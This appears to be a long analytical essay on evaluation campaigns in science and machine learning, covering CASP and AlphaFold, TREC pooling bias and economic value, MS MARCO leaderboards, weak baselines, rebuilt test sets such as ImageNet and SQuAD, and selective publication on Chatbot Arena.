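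One such problem is how an antibody attaches to its target molecule. AlphaFold relies heavily on evolutionary information, and there is usually none linking the two. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of its targets as highly challenging, particularly those with antibodies, and reports that each group got only about a quarter of the challenging ones right. The group that did best on targets with antibodies or nanobodies, which are smaller relatives of antibodies, began with traditional physics-based docking, which tries out ways of fitting two molecules together. It then refined the results with several versions of AlphaFold. Scores were still poor for three of the eight targets, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues say it isn't clear how much of the success came from the docking.

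The result was clearer for RNA, a molecule related to DNA that also folds into complex shapes. On 42 targets, the best deep learning entries did no better than traditional methods, and almost every prediction was poor unless the structure of a related molecule was available. The predictions usually got the standard pairs between RNA's building blocks right, but not the unusual pairs that help determine the overall shape. For one target, the closest prediction missed all six unusual pairs seen in the experiment and included one that wasn't there. The best group overall, Vfold, combined a physics-based method with AlphaFold3.

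These results support keeping older methods in use, although two successful hybrids don't prove that dropping the older methods would have slowed progress. Contact prediction is the better example because its history is complete. If CASP had dropped categories without recent gains, it would have dropped contact prediction in 2007, eleven years before contact prediction transformed the results. The researchers who improved it might have continued anyway, but CASP gave them a way to measure their methods.

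CASP has been less successful at getting people to discuss methods that don't yet win. Moult and colleagues acknowledge that the format draws attention to results "at the expense of methods". In 2004 the organisers set aside a day of the meeting for promising methods, and participants disliked it. "I don't come to CASP to listen to talks about things that don't work," one said. The organisers did not hold another such day in 2006.

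### How much credit CASP deserves

In 2007, Moult and colleagues wrote that it was hard to know how much of the progress since 1994 would have happened without CASP. They were more confident that the competition had made clear which methods worked and where the obstacles were. They also thought it had reduced, though not eliminated, misleading claims in journals.

CASP had been running for 24 years when DeepMind first entered with AlphaFold, and for most of that time the main scores barely improved, so a well-run competition was not enough to ensure progress. But it gave DeepMind a clear test. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* (2026), CASP co-founder Moult says the company chose the problem because it could show cleanly, to itself as well as to others, whether it had succeeded. This is his account, not DeepMind's, but it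 fits what happened. Because the competition was blind, people also believed the 2020 result very quickly, even though earlier claims of success in the field had proved unfounded.

Data was also essential. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein sequences and on structures that laboratories had measured over decades and deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Lupas and colleagues put the public investment behind such data at many billions of dollars.

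More recent work gives an idea of how much sequence data contributes to predictions. *RumiFold* (2026) tested several models that receive only the target's own sequence, without an alignment of related ones. On 34 targets from the 2020 round, the RumiFold model scored about 45 on the GDT_TS scale and another model, SimpleFold, scored about 52. AlphaFold2's median of 92.4 came from a different selection of targets and a very different network, so missing alignments can't account for the whole gap. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with general-purpose coding agents, whose predictions were reasonably good with access to sequence and structure databases and much worse without it.

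RNA structure prediction is the closest thing to a control case. It has had its own blind competition, RNA-Puzzles, and CASP added an RNA category in 2022. RNA researchers had the same deep learning techniques and generation of computers as protein researchers, but far fewer known structures, which Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider the likely main reason for the poor results. The Protein Data Bank released just 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. The comparison is imperfect because RNA may also be inherently harder to predict, but it suggests that a competition and modern computing can't make up for scarce data.

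The effect of computing power is harder to separate from that of better network designs, since AlphaFold2 depended on both. Attention came from language research, independently of CASP. The idea of training one network to go from sequence to structure was more closely connected to CASP, because the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi proposed it publicly after the 2018 round. On this evidence, CASP attracted a capable outsider, proved that the outsider had succeeded, and gave researchers a reliable account between rounds of what had worked, but it did not create the means of solving the problem.

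### The funding gap and the move to harder targets

Running the competition costs very little compared with producing the data. A US National Institutes of Health grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2024), shows an award of $638,990 for the 2024 fiscal year and a project period ending on 31 May 2025. Google DeepMind gave CASP money after the grant lapsed.

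A gift from the most famous entrant could compromise a competition that depended on the organisers' opinions. CASP already had close ties to its entrants. Its advisory board for 2026 lists John Jumper, who co-created AlphaFold2, and David Baker, whose group was DeepMind's nearest human-run rival on the protein from Lupas's laboratory. The main safeguards are the measured structures, which no sponsor can alter, and the independent assessors, who may not enter the parts of the competition that they judge (CASP, 2026). A sponsor could still try to influence which targets the organisers choose, but the targets chosen for the following round disadvantaged DeepMind.

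For the seventeenth round, in 2026, the organisers looked for problems on which current methods fail. CASP's rule of thumb for laboratories proposing targets was that a target was probably too easy if AlphaFold3 could produce a high-quality model of it, and "If it struggles, we want it." Antibodies and other immune molecules bound to their targets became a separate category. The organisers also asked for RNA and DNA without known relatives, proteins that switch between several shapes, drug-like molecules bound to proteins, and assemblies of more than 1,000 amino acids. Teams first had to predict a protein complex without knowing how many copies of each component it contained, which biologists often don't know.

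Because the new rule selects targets that AlphaFold3 fails on, a method that is equally accurate on average but makes its mistakes on different proteins will look better than AlphaFold3 in this round. Beating AlphaFold3 therefore shows that a method can do better on some of the proteins AlphaFold3 gets wrong, but not that it is more accurate in general. The targets are also harder by design, so average scores from 2026 are a poor guide to progress since 2024.

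Not every choice of target followed from earlier results. The organisers named proteins embedded in cell membranes as a critical weakness of current methods, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues had found that models of these proteins were as accurate as models of other proteins. That finding came from only 15 cases across three rounds, so it was reasonable to collect more.

Keeping a target's structure secret no longer guarantees that it is new to the program predicting it, because a network may have trained on a very similar structure and reproduce that one. *RNA Puzzles 2026* (Miao, 2026) calls such data leakage a real risk and recommends judging targets that resemble the training data separately from those unlike anything in it. The CASP organisers had the same difficulty in 2024 with proteins that take several shapes. When the archive already held a similar shape, they could not easily tell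 whether a program had predicted the answer or taken it from the archive.

Interest in the competition did not fade after the success on single proteins. Partway through the 2026 season, CASP listed 269 registered groups and had released 35 RNA targets.

The conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin ranked first for single proteins, protein complexes overall, immune complexes, and predicting how many copies of each component a complex contains. For complexes of proteins with RNA or DNA, it ranked first among automatic servers.

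The team's program, EnsembleFold, gathers additional evolutionary information, runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects from the structures they produce. The 2024 results had suggested that this could work. For drug-like molecules bound to proteins, at least one group had submitted an accurate model for almost every target, while most individual methods had failed on many. Xinhua's information came from the supercomputing centre, and its report gives ranks without scores. Without scores, we can't tell whether the team placed first on immune complexes by solving most of them or whether even good entries got most of them wrong, as happened with the hardest complexes in 2024.

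## What the TREC retrieval campaign built and what it was worth

TREC's answer keys depend on people who read documents and decide which are relevant, but nobody can read half a million documents for each of fifty questions. TREC therefore uses the entrants' results to choose what its judges read. This makes large answer keys practical, but the keys might be unfair to later systems.

### How TREC makes its answer key

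The main task from 1992 to 1999 was ad hoc search, in which a system looks for documents on a new subject in a fixed collection. Voorhees and Harman, in *The Text Retrieval Conferences (TRECs)*, describe the yearly cycle:

1. NIST gives every team the same documents, about two gigabytes of text, largely news articles and government publications.
2. NIST's assessors write 50 new topics. A topic states what somebody wants to know and what would make a document relevant. Each team turns it into a query in its own way.
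3. Each team returns a ranked list of documents for every topic. A full set of these lists is called a run.
4. NIST takes the top 100 documents for each topic from the runs and merges them into one pool without duplicates.
5. An assessor, normally the one who wrote the topic, marks each document in the pool as relevant or not. Every document outside the pool counts as not relevant.
6. NIST scores the runs, and the teams meet to compare methods.

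TREC's topics are new each year, so nobody can tune a system to them. Sparck Jones (2000), in *Further reflections on TREC*, adds that teams could practise on earlier collections but could submit only two official runs and had little time to produce them. With few exceptions, the sponsoring agencies did not pay teams to enter, but the number of participating systems still rose from 25 in 1992 to 56 in 1998.

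Pooling spares assessors much of the reading. In the 1999 round (TREC-8), 41 teams submitted 129 runs on about 525,000 documents. According to *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022), NIST pooled 71 of those runs and its assessors judged 86,830 documents, about 1,700 per topic. Judging every document for every topic would have taken 26 million decisions.

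### How a pool can mark down a new kind of system

For one of the first TREC topics, systems had to find documents about government subsidies to the aircraft maker Airbus. Suppose two systems, A and B, both work by matching words, and the organisers pool only the top three documents from each. A returns D1, D2 and D3, and B returns D2, D4 and D1. The pool contains four documents, and the assessor marks D1, D2 and D4 as relevant.

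Years later, someone tests system C, which can recognise relevant articles even if they use none of the topic's words. C returns D5, D1 and D6. All three are relevant, but nobody judged D5 or D6, so they count as wrong.

TREC's usual measure is average precision. At each relevant document in a list, the scorer works out what share of the documents so far are relevant. The scorer then adds up these shares and divides by the total number of known relevant documents, so a relevant document that the system missed adds nothing. If D1, D2, D4, D5 and D6 are the only relevant documents in the collection, the scores are:

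| System | Top three documents | Average precision with the pooled key | Average precision with a complete key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | D1, D2, D3 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| B | D2, D4, D1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| C | D5, D1, D6 | 0.17 | 0.60 |

C is as good as B and better than A, but it ranks last under the pooled answer key. Its score drops so much because it places unjudged relevant documents near the top. An interpretability competition would have the same problem if its organisers built the answer key from components that existing circuit-finding methods had picked out.

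### Tests of the bias

NIST can check for this bias by rescoring the runs as if one team had never taken part. *Building Reusable Test Collections* (Voorhees, 2020) describes the procedure. The organisers delete from the key every relevant document that only that team found, rescore all the runs, and see how far the team falls. On TREC-8, fully automatic runs fell very little. Manual runs, in which people helped with the searching, fell further because they had contributed most of the relevant documents that only one team found. However, the test can only simulate newcomers that resemble the systems of the time.

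Neural retrieval systems let researchers run the test with systems that were really new. These systems turn queries and documents into vectors and can match texts that have few words in common. Many researchers doubted that the old collections could score them fairly. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin ran three neural systems on TREC-8, along with two versions of BM25, a standard word-matching formula from the 1990s. They pooled the top 50 documents from these five runs and from 52 runs from 1999 that had not contributed to the original pools. Assessors then judged the 3,842 documents that had not been judged before. Only 158 were relevant, and 18 of the 50 topics gained no relevant documents.

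Voorhees and colleagues then rescored all 134 runs with the larger key and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of runs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For mean average precision (average precision averaged over the topics), τ was 0.993, so only about 30 of the 8,911 pairs changed order. Rankings on single topics could shift more. On one topic with 28 known relevant documents, the assessors found four more, and a neural run rose 53 places, though its average precision rose only from 0.002 to 0.019.

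This is good evidence that the TREC-8 key is fair to these three systems, but they weren't strong competitors. Two scored below plain BM25. The researchers had trained all three on a different collection and did no tuning, so better-adapted versions might have found more unjudged documents. Voorhees and colleagues think such documents are unlikely to change the results much, because a system would have to find many unknown relevant documents and rank them above most of the known ones. Two of the three researchers work at NIST, which has an interest in the result, but the assessors did not know which system had retrieved a document.

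Human searchers did much to make the old key complete. Of its 4,728 relevant documents, 1,131 came only from manual runs. When Voorhees and colleagues rebuilt the pools with the neural runs in place of the manual ones, they recovered fewer than 100 of those 1,131. The ranking still changed little (τ = 0.98), partly because the manual runs were so much better than the rest that they stayed ahead without the documents only they had found.

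Voorhees and colleagues limit their conclusion to collections with deep pools from varied and effective runs, which are expensive to build. In a much larger collection, the top 100 places fill up with documents that merely repeat the topic's words. In 2017 NIST tried an algorithm that sends assessors to whichever runs have been yielding relevant documents. It finds many relevant documents with little judging, but they may come mostly from one system. In one of Voorhees's tests, a single run supplied a third of the relevant documents in the answer key for one topic. She concludes that organisers should aim for an unbiased set of relevant documents rather than the largest one.

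System rankings are less stable when the pools are shallow. Between April and August 2020, NIST and its partners built a collection of research papers on COVID-19 in five quick rounds. The first round had 143 submissions and about 8,500 judgments on 30 topics, roughly a sixth as many judgments per topic as TREC-8. When Voorhees added the second round's judgments and rescored the first-round entries, τ between the old and new rankings was about 0.95, and one entry moved 33 places when ranked by the precision of its top five results.

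### How much search improved

Winning scores could not show whether search was improving, because NIST changed the topics every year and later ones were harder. To measure progress, researchers at Cornell University took the seven versions of their search system, SMART, that they had used at TREC from 1992 to 1998 and ran each one on all seven years' test sets. The 1998 version did markedly better than the 1992 version on every test set. Voorhees and Harman estimated that effectiveness had about doubled, so a system that used to find three relevant documents in its top ten could now be expected to find six.

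Later versions had an advantage on the early test sets because the Cornell researchers had already seen those answers. But the improvement was also large on the 1998 test set, whose answers no version could have been tuned to. Voorhees and Harman considered SMART representative because other leading systems did about as well.

Retrieval systems made most of their gains early in TREC, and Harman and Buckley (2009) note in *Overview of the Reliable Information Access Workshop* that improvement had generally levelled off by 1998. This was partly because some teams had moved on to newer tasks, such as searching across languages. The larger reason was that the new techniques helped on some topics and hurt on others, so average performance stayed flat.

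In 2003 Harman, Buckley and 26 others spent six weeks examining why seven leading research systems failed. They got through 45 topics, spending 11 to 40 person-hours on each, and found patterns that average scores could not have shown. The systems returned different documents but usually failed on a topic for the same reason. For well over half of the topics, existing techniques should have been able to do much better, but nobody knew how to predict which technique would suit which topic.

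BM25 is better evidence of TREC's value than SMART's improvement, which TREC may not have caused, because BM25's history connects it to TREC's data. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *MS MARCO*, explain that TREC's documents were longer than those in earlier collections and varied much more in length, which older formulas handled badly. By the third round, researchers had developed formulas that coped much better, including BM25. It later worked well on web pages and in many commercial systems, so it was not just fitted to TREC's test. However, later published gains on TREC collections did not accumulate.

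TREC also ran nearly all its experiments without real users, an important omission. Sparck Jones concluded from the first six rounds that statistical methods performed as well as any, and that the user's request affected results far more than anything else. She wanted the next phase to study searching in context, including what the user contributes.

### The 2010 economic assessment

In 2008 NIST hired RTI International, a non-profit research institute, to estimate what TREC had been worth. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, compared the years 1991 to 2009 with a hypothetical history without anything like TREC. They acknowledge that another agency might eventually have set up a similar programme, in which case the true benefit of NIST's would be smaller.

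A web survey advertised on the mailing lists of TREC and the main professional society for search research drew 404 replies. The analysis used the 93 from people at US organisations, 61 of whom worked at universities and 28 at companies. The share of each resource's users who called it very important to their research was 85% for the test collections and 82% for the evaluation methods, but only 55% for the workshops.

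Rowe and colleagues first planned to ask how much time and money TREC had saved. In early interviews, researchers couldn't say what they would have done without it, so the survey used a bidding game instead. It asked whether TREC had contributed at least a certain sum to the respondent's organisation, then raised the sum after a yes or lowered it after a no. The formula for the sum was:

Y = (M + N × R × V × P) × X

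M is the annual membership fee for an organisation that distributes language data, about $20,000 for a university and $200,000 for a company. N is the number of search researchers in the respondent's organisation, and R is the share of them the respondent could speak for. V is the annual cost of one researcher, about $146,000. P is a percentage that starts at 50% and changes with each answer, and X is the number of years the respondent's organisation had used TREC.

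An employee who could speak for all ten researchers at a company that had used TREC for ten years would first see a figure of about $9.3 million. Answering yes would raise it to $12.2 million, and answering no would lower it to $5.7 million. With P at zero, the figure would still be $2 million, but respondents who rejected that could name their own amount. Rowe and colleagues warn that the opening figure in such games can influence the final answer. They chose the method partly because they didn't know how many people would reply, and better methods need larger samples.

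The reported benefits added up to $105 million in 2009 dollars. Rowe and colleagues extrapolated to organisations that had not replied, in proportion to research spending, and got $153 million. TREC had cost $29 million to run, and participants had spent another $1 million attending its workshops. After discounting all the sums at 7% a year, Rowe and colleagues calculated a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3.35 for the reported benefits and 5.07 for the extrapolated ones. Their text gives the running cost as $41.7 million at one point, but the items listed there add up to $29 million, so the larger figure is probably a mistake.

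The most quoted result is an estimate that Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching the web without TREC. Rowe and colleagues calculated it from two survey estimates. Respondents estimated that improvements in search engines between 1999 and 2009 had cut the time needed to find something on the web by about half, and on average they credited TREC with 32% of that improvement. Rowe and colleagues left the hours out of both ratios because the survey estimates were highly subjective and because people with worse search engines might have searched less.

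The 32% estimate deserves little weight. It came from TREC users, few of whom could have known how much of a commercial search engine's progress came from outside the company. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving search research, but he also told Rowe and colleagues that it had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind those of search companies in size. Most of the period the estimate covers falls after that point.

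The lower ratio, 3.35, is better founded but still rough. Companies account for $90 million of the $105 million in benefits, so most of the total rests on the guesses of at most 28 people. Rowe and colleagues admit that many respondents probably took part because they had benefited. But the ratio counts no benefit for organisations that did not reply, foreign researchers or people who use search engines. TREC would have cost more than it was worth to the respondents only if they had overstated their benefits more than threefold. It probably paid for itself, but the survey data are too rough to establish by how much.

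### The annual campaign and the open leaderboard

TREC's yearly topics gave teams little training data. Microsoft's MS MARCO datasets, which it began releasing in 2016, have hundreds of thousands of training queries but usually only one document marked as relevant for each. Two open leaderboards use them, one for ranking short passages and one for ranking whole web pages. From 2019, TREC's deep learning track used the same data in a yearly competition with new queries and a single deadline. NIST's assessors judged many documents per query on a four-point scale. Craswell and colleagues, several of whom ran these competitions, could therefore compare open leaderboards with a yearly competition on nearly the same problem.

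The leaderboard spread a new method very quickly. In January 2019, Rodrigo Nogueira and Kyunghyun Cho entered a system based on BERT, a language model that Google had trained on large amounts of text. The top passage score jumped, and BERT-based entries dominated the leaderboard almost at once. Jimmy Lin and other critics had questioned whether earlier neural systems really beat well-tuned older ones. Lin publicly withdrew his objections after other groups reproduced the BERT results. The training data mattered as much as the ranking, because BERT's performance improved steadily with more examples.

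Craswell and colleagues think TREC's single deadline protects best against overfitting, a leaderboard somewhat less well, and a published collection least, because researchers can test against it in private as often as they like. Each TREC test set becomes such a collection once the competition ends. On the MS MARCO leaderboards, each group could submit at most two runs a month, only one of which could be a minor variation, and all submissions were public.

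Craswell and colleagues tested whether luck had decided the rankings by drawing 1,000 random resamples of the leaderboard's queries, each as large as the original set. The leading web-page system came first in 91% of them and the leading passage system in 73%, and neither ever fell below third. But resampling the same queries can't reveal overfitting to them, so the organisers had also required every web-page entry to include results for 45 queries that did not count towards the public score.

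On those hidden queries, the leading system's average rank over the resamples was third or fourth with MS MARCO's labels, depending on the metric, and fifth or sixth with NIST's. The group behind it had submitted only twice, so repeated submission is unlikely to explain the drop. Some of the drop could be chance, because there were 45 queries instead of 5,793. Some rivals had also entered TREC and may have trained on NIST's earlier labels. The leader still beat the official baseline, which ranked 38th, by a wide margin under every combination of labels and metric. The leaderboard therefore identified large improvements reliably, but it could not reliably show which of the top few systems was best.

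The gains were less certain on other collections. Voorhees and colleagues tested three neural systems, all trained on MS MARCO, on the TREC-8 collection. The best, which used BERT, scored 0.273 in mean average precision. BM25 scored 0.252 alone and 0.275 with an older technique that adds words from the top results to the query. Other researchers got record scores on similar news collections, often by training further on a second dataset, whereas BM25 needs no training data. Craswell and colleagues name ease of use in new settings as a goal that the newer systems had not yet reached. Neither competition measured the resources needed to run a system, so entrants had no reason to limit them.

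TREC has also served as a model for other campaigns. *The Evaluation Campaigns* (Harman, 2019) traces Europe's CLEF to TREC's work on searching across languages and describes similar series in Japan and India. By 2019 such campaigns also covered problems far from document search, such as identifying birds by their calls. TREC's deep learning track was in its fifth year in 2023, three decades after the first conference (*Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track*, 2025).

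## Re-examined results and fresh test sets

TREC's answer keys stay in use long after each competition ends, and many papers have reported improvements on them. Researchers who gathered published document search scores to see whether they rose over the years found much less progress than the papers had claimed. For image and language tasks, other researchers built new test sets following the original procedure, ran the old systems on them, and found that most of the progress was real.

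### Gains that did not add up

In *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues (2009) examined a decade of papers from two leading search conferences and found 108 that reported scores on TREC collections. They published a fuller account the same year in *Improvements that don't add up*. Many of the 108 papers claimed statistically significant improvements, but scores on the collection from the 1998 competition showed no clear trend between 1998 and 2008. Hardly any paper beat the best automatic entry from the original competition, even though that entry's designers worked without hindsight. The free search program Terrier scored 0.248 in mean average precision on this collection, and only four of the results published after its 2005 release were higher.

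Weak baselines can produce this pattern without anyone reporting a false number. Suppose the best known system scores 0.28. Two teams each start from a basic system that scores 0.20 and add a different new technique, one reaching 0.22 and the other 0.23. Both have improved on their baseline by at least 10%, but neither has come near 0.28. The work would still be useful if adding both techniques to the best system raised its score to 0.33. Often they don't raise it that much, because they use the same information as each other or as something the best system already does.

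Researchers also had little reason to look for a stronger baseline because, as Lin points out in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2018), careful tuning of the baseline only shrinks the margin by which a new method wins. The results were also hard to compare because the 108 papers used 83 variants of the test collections. However, Armstrong and colleagues found continuing improvement on a 2003 web search task, so their method could detect progress where it occurred.

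Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, argue that readers interpreted the 2009 charts too pessimistically. TREC's best score, marked by a line on the charts, usually came from systems that used the full text of each topic, whereas many later papers used only its short title. Later results beat TREC's best title-only entries more than once, and on two of the collections most published results did so.

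Kharazmi and colleagues, though, reached a harsher conclusion about weak baselines than the original study. Armstrong and colleagues had found that common techniques usually, but not always, still helped when combined. Kharazmi and colleagues tested newer techniques for diversifying results, so that a search for an ambiguous phrase covers several of its meanings. They applied nine versions to 71 TREC entries, which they grouped by score into weak, medium and strong baselines. The most successful version significantly improved 18 of the 19 weak baselines, 29 of the 42 medium ones and 3 of the 10 strong ones. That version also had an unrealistic advantage, because it used TREC's own list of the subtopics that a good answer should cover.

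Seven of the nine versions did not significantly improve any of the ten strong baselines, and five made between two and eight of them significantly worse. The strong baselines still had room to improve, since an ideal reordering of the same documents scored well above what the techniques achieved. Success on a weak baseline was therefore little evidence that a technique would improve a strong one. However, Akcay and colleagues later reported that diversification gains did add up after better tuning, so the question isn't settled.

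### Neural search before and after pretraining

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, repeated the survey for Robust04, a TREC collection from 2004 with 249 topics. They extracted average precision from 109 papers published between 2005 and 2018, 18 of which used neural networks to rank documents. They again found no upward trend:

- Only 6 papers beat the best entry from the 2004 competition, which scored 0.333. The highest score, 0.3686, dated from 2009 and did not come from a neural system.
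- In 36 papers, the baseline scored below the median 2004 entry.
- In 65 papers, even the best result fell below what a free toolkit achieved at its default settings with query expansion, which adds words from the top results to the query.

Some of these papers had other aims, such as faster search, so a low score doesn't always mean a failed attempt at better ranking. Lin made a more direct comparison between tuned BM25 with query expansion and the results of two new neural papers, under the same test conditions. BM25 matched one paper (0.2973 against 0.2971) and clearly beat the other (0.299 against 0.272).

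Yang and colleagues then tested whether five neural models could improve on a strong baseline, a comparison many papers had avoided. They combined each model's scores with those of the tuned baseline, which reached 0.3033 alone. One model raised this to 0.3152, a statistically significant gain, while the other four made no significant difference. All the implementations came from a single toolkit, so better ones might have helped more. Yang and colleagues suggest that TREC may have too few relevance judgments to train a network to match meanings rather than words.

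Pretrained language models eased that shortage because they learn from large amounts of ordinary text before being trained to rank documents. Yang and colleagues cite an early example from 2019, CEDR, which scored 0.538 on Robust04 by a measure of the top 20 results, compared with 0.472 for the best of their own five models. CEDR's developers did not report average precision, so its result is not directly comparable with the 2009 record.

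BERT's gains on MS MARCO changed Lin's mind, but a system trained only on MS MARCO did no better on TREC-8 than BM25 with query expansion. Pretraining did improve search, but each new collection still needed a strong baseline. An interpretability competition that let entrants choose their own baselines would risk the same illusion of progress.

### New test sets made by the old recipe

A lower score on a new test set has three possible causes, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, separate as follows:

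old score − new score = effect of adapting to the old test set + difference in difficulty + sampling error

With 10,000 test images, sampling error is about one percentage point. The other two causes are hard to separate for a single model, but testing many models helps. Later models have had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set. If adaptation explained their higher scores, their advantage over earlier models would shrink on new data. Researchers can check this by plotting new scores against old ones and fitting a line. A slope well below 1 suggests overfitting, while a slope of 1 or more means later gains carried over in full.

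Recht and colleagues used this approach on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had competed on for almost a decade. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, did the same for SQuAD, in which a system answers a question by picking out words from a passage. Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, rebuilt the test set of a 2003 shared task on finding the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Rebecca Roelofs and others, needed no new data because Kaggle already splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Entrants see their public scores throughout the competition and their private scores only at the end.

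| Task | New test cases | Change in score | Slope | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 images from the same source | 3 to 15 points lower | 1.69 | Almost unchanged |
| ImageNet | 10,000 images from the same source | 11 to 14 points lower | 1.11 | Almost unchanged; the top model came third |
| Kaggle | Private part of each test set | Overfitting typically under 1 point | Close to 1 | Not studied |
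| SQuAD | 7,938 questions on Wikipedia articles | 1.5 points apart on average | 0.92 | Old scores predict new ones almost perfectly |
| CoNLL-2003 | News articles from December 2020 | From 20% lower to 1% higher | 2.73 | Some models moved by 7 to 11 places |

The ImageNet drop was so large that a 2018 model did about as well on the new images as models from five years earlier had done on the old ones. Recht and colleagues traced much of the drop to how the photographs were chosen. Paid workers had selected the candidate photographs that showed a named object, and the researchers used these choices to make three correctly labeled test sets from the same pool. On the set where workers had selected the average photograph 73% of the time, models scored about 12 points lower than on the original test set. They scored 3 points lower on the set where the figure was 85%, and 2 points higher where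 it was 93%.

A seemingly minor rule for choosing photographs thus moved scores by 14 points, about as much as the full range across the convolutional networks tested, excluding the oldest. The order of the models hardly changed. Overfitting could still have gone unnoticed if adapting to the old images had inflated every model's score equally, because the slope would look the same.

The Kaggle study fills that gap, because a random split makes the public and private cases equally difficult. Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 competitions, 34 of them scored by simple accuracy. Even a contest with 35,000 submissions showed no large difference between public and private scores. Five of the 34 had larger differences, but these contests had very small test sets or a split that wasn't properly random.

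A closer look did reveal some overfitting. In several of the largest contests, the gaps were bigger than chance would explain. They were largest among the top tenth of submissions and smallest among each team's first attempt, as expected if leaderboard feedback caused them, but the effect was only about one point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a test set of at least 10,000 examples to guard against overfitting. They chose not to study changes in ranking, because noise alone can reorder entries with nearly equal scores.

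For SQuAD, Miller and colleagues closely followed the original procedure. They drew from the same list of Wikipedia articles, used text from around the original publication date, and gave crowdworkers the same instructions and interface. They then ran more than 100 systems as originally submitted and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall over the words in an answer. The slope of 0.92 means that a 10-point gain on the old questions became about 9 points on the new ones. Miller and colleagues see no evidence of overfitting, since the new scores rise in a straight line with the old ones and do not level off among the best systems, though slight overfitting could explain the smaller gains.

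The same systems did worse on passages from other sources, losing 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. The researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves and lost at most 3 points, so the new questions were not much harder for people.

The ranking changed substantially only for CoNLL-2003. Liu and Ritter trained more than 20 models on the original news articles from 1996 and tested them on articles from 2020. One pretrained model rose 11 places, while several that had done very well on the old test fell 6 to 8. Two further experiments suggest that the age of the data explains these changes, although the pattern looks like overfitting.

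First, Liu and Ritter reshuffled the original articles into new training and test sets and retrained the models. Nearly all scored slightly higher than before, whereas models overfitted to the old test articles should have scored lower. This was only one reshuffle, and its test articles may have been easier than average. Second, they took ELMo, a language model trained on news from 2007 to 2011, and retrained it on news from 2016 to 2019. Its drop in score on the 2020 articles shrank from 5.7% to 1.4%. The old test scores had therefore understated progress, because the newer models were better at handling names and topics that had appeared since the 1990s.

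Reusing a test set thus accounted for a drop of a point or two at most, while changing the source of the text or the choice of photographs lowered scores by more than ten points. Weak baselines were also a bigger problem than overfitting, because they hid a lack of progress for years.

### Hardt's explanation

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the Ladder and of the Kaggle study, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Machine learning researchers put test sets on the internet, although statisticians recommended locking them away. Hardt argues that this worked because a benchmark is useful for how it ranks models. The scores themselves change even between similar datasets.

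Hardt's research group tested this claim with ImageNot, a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet in everything except size and number of categories. People had carefully checked ImageNet's pictures, whereas ImageNot's came from a noisy web crawl that matched pictures to categories by their captions. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, popular image models trained on each dataset ranked in exactly the same order, and each model improved on its predecessors by a similar amount.

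One explanation for the stable rankings is that models tend to get the same images right and wrong. Hardt and Recht point to this overlap, and *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, by Mania, Miller and colleagues, measures it. If two models were each right on 80% of images and their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of images. ImageNet models agree far more often than they would if their errors were unrelated. A lucky choice of test images therefore helps them all, and leaves few images on which one model could gain an undeserved lead. By the same reasoning, a competition among very different kinds of method should be less protected against such leads.

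Hardt expects rankings to be less reliable for current language models. Their developers train them on different collections of web text, so a weaker model may win because it was trained on more text like the test. Fine-tuning every model on the same task data before the test can correct for this. Many benchmarks also combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, which makes the ranking sensitive to irrelevant changes. For example, adding a few weak models can change the order of the top models.

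### Entrants who choose which scores to publish

The studies of old test sets mostly covered models whose scores were public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens on Chatbot Arena when companies can test models privately and publish only the one they prefer. On this leaderboard, members of the public type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into scores by fitting a strength π to each model, so that model i beats model j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ).

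Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants that Meta tested in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025. Google tested 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories tested none. The practice invites the winner's curse, and the public cannot see how many variants a company tested. To measure the effect, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

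The 17-point gap between the identical copies is well within their margins of error, which were about 20 points each. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical entries would score roughly 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues' simulation is less helpful because they give the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned critique, objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the scores would vary. In its own simulation, 50 identical entries produced a negligible effect.

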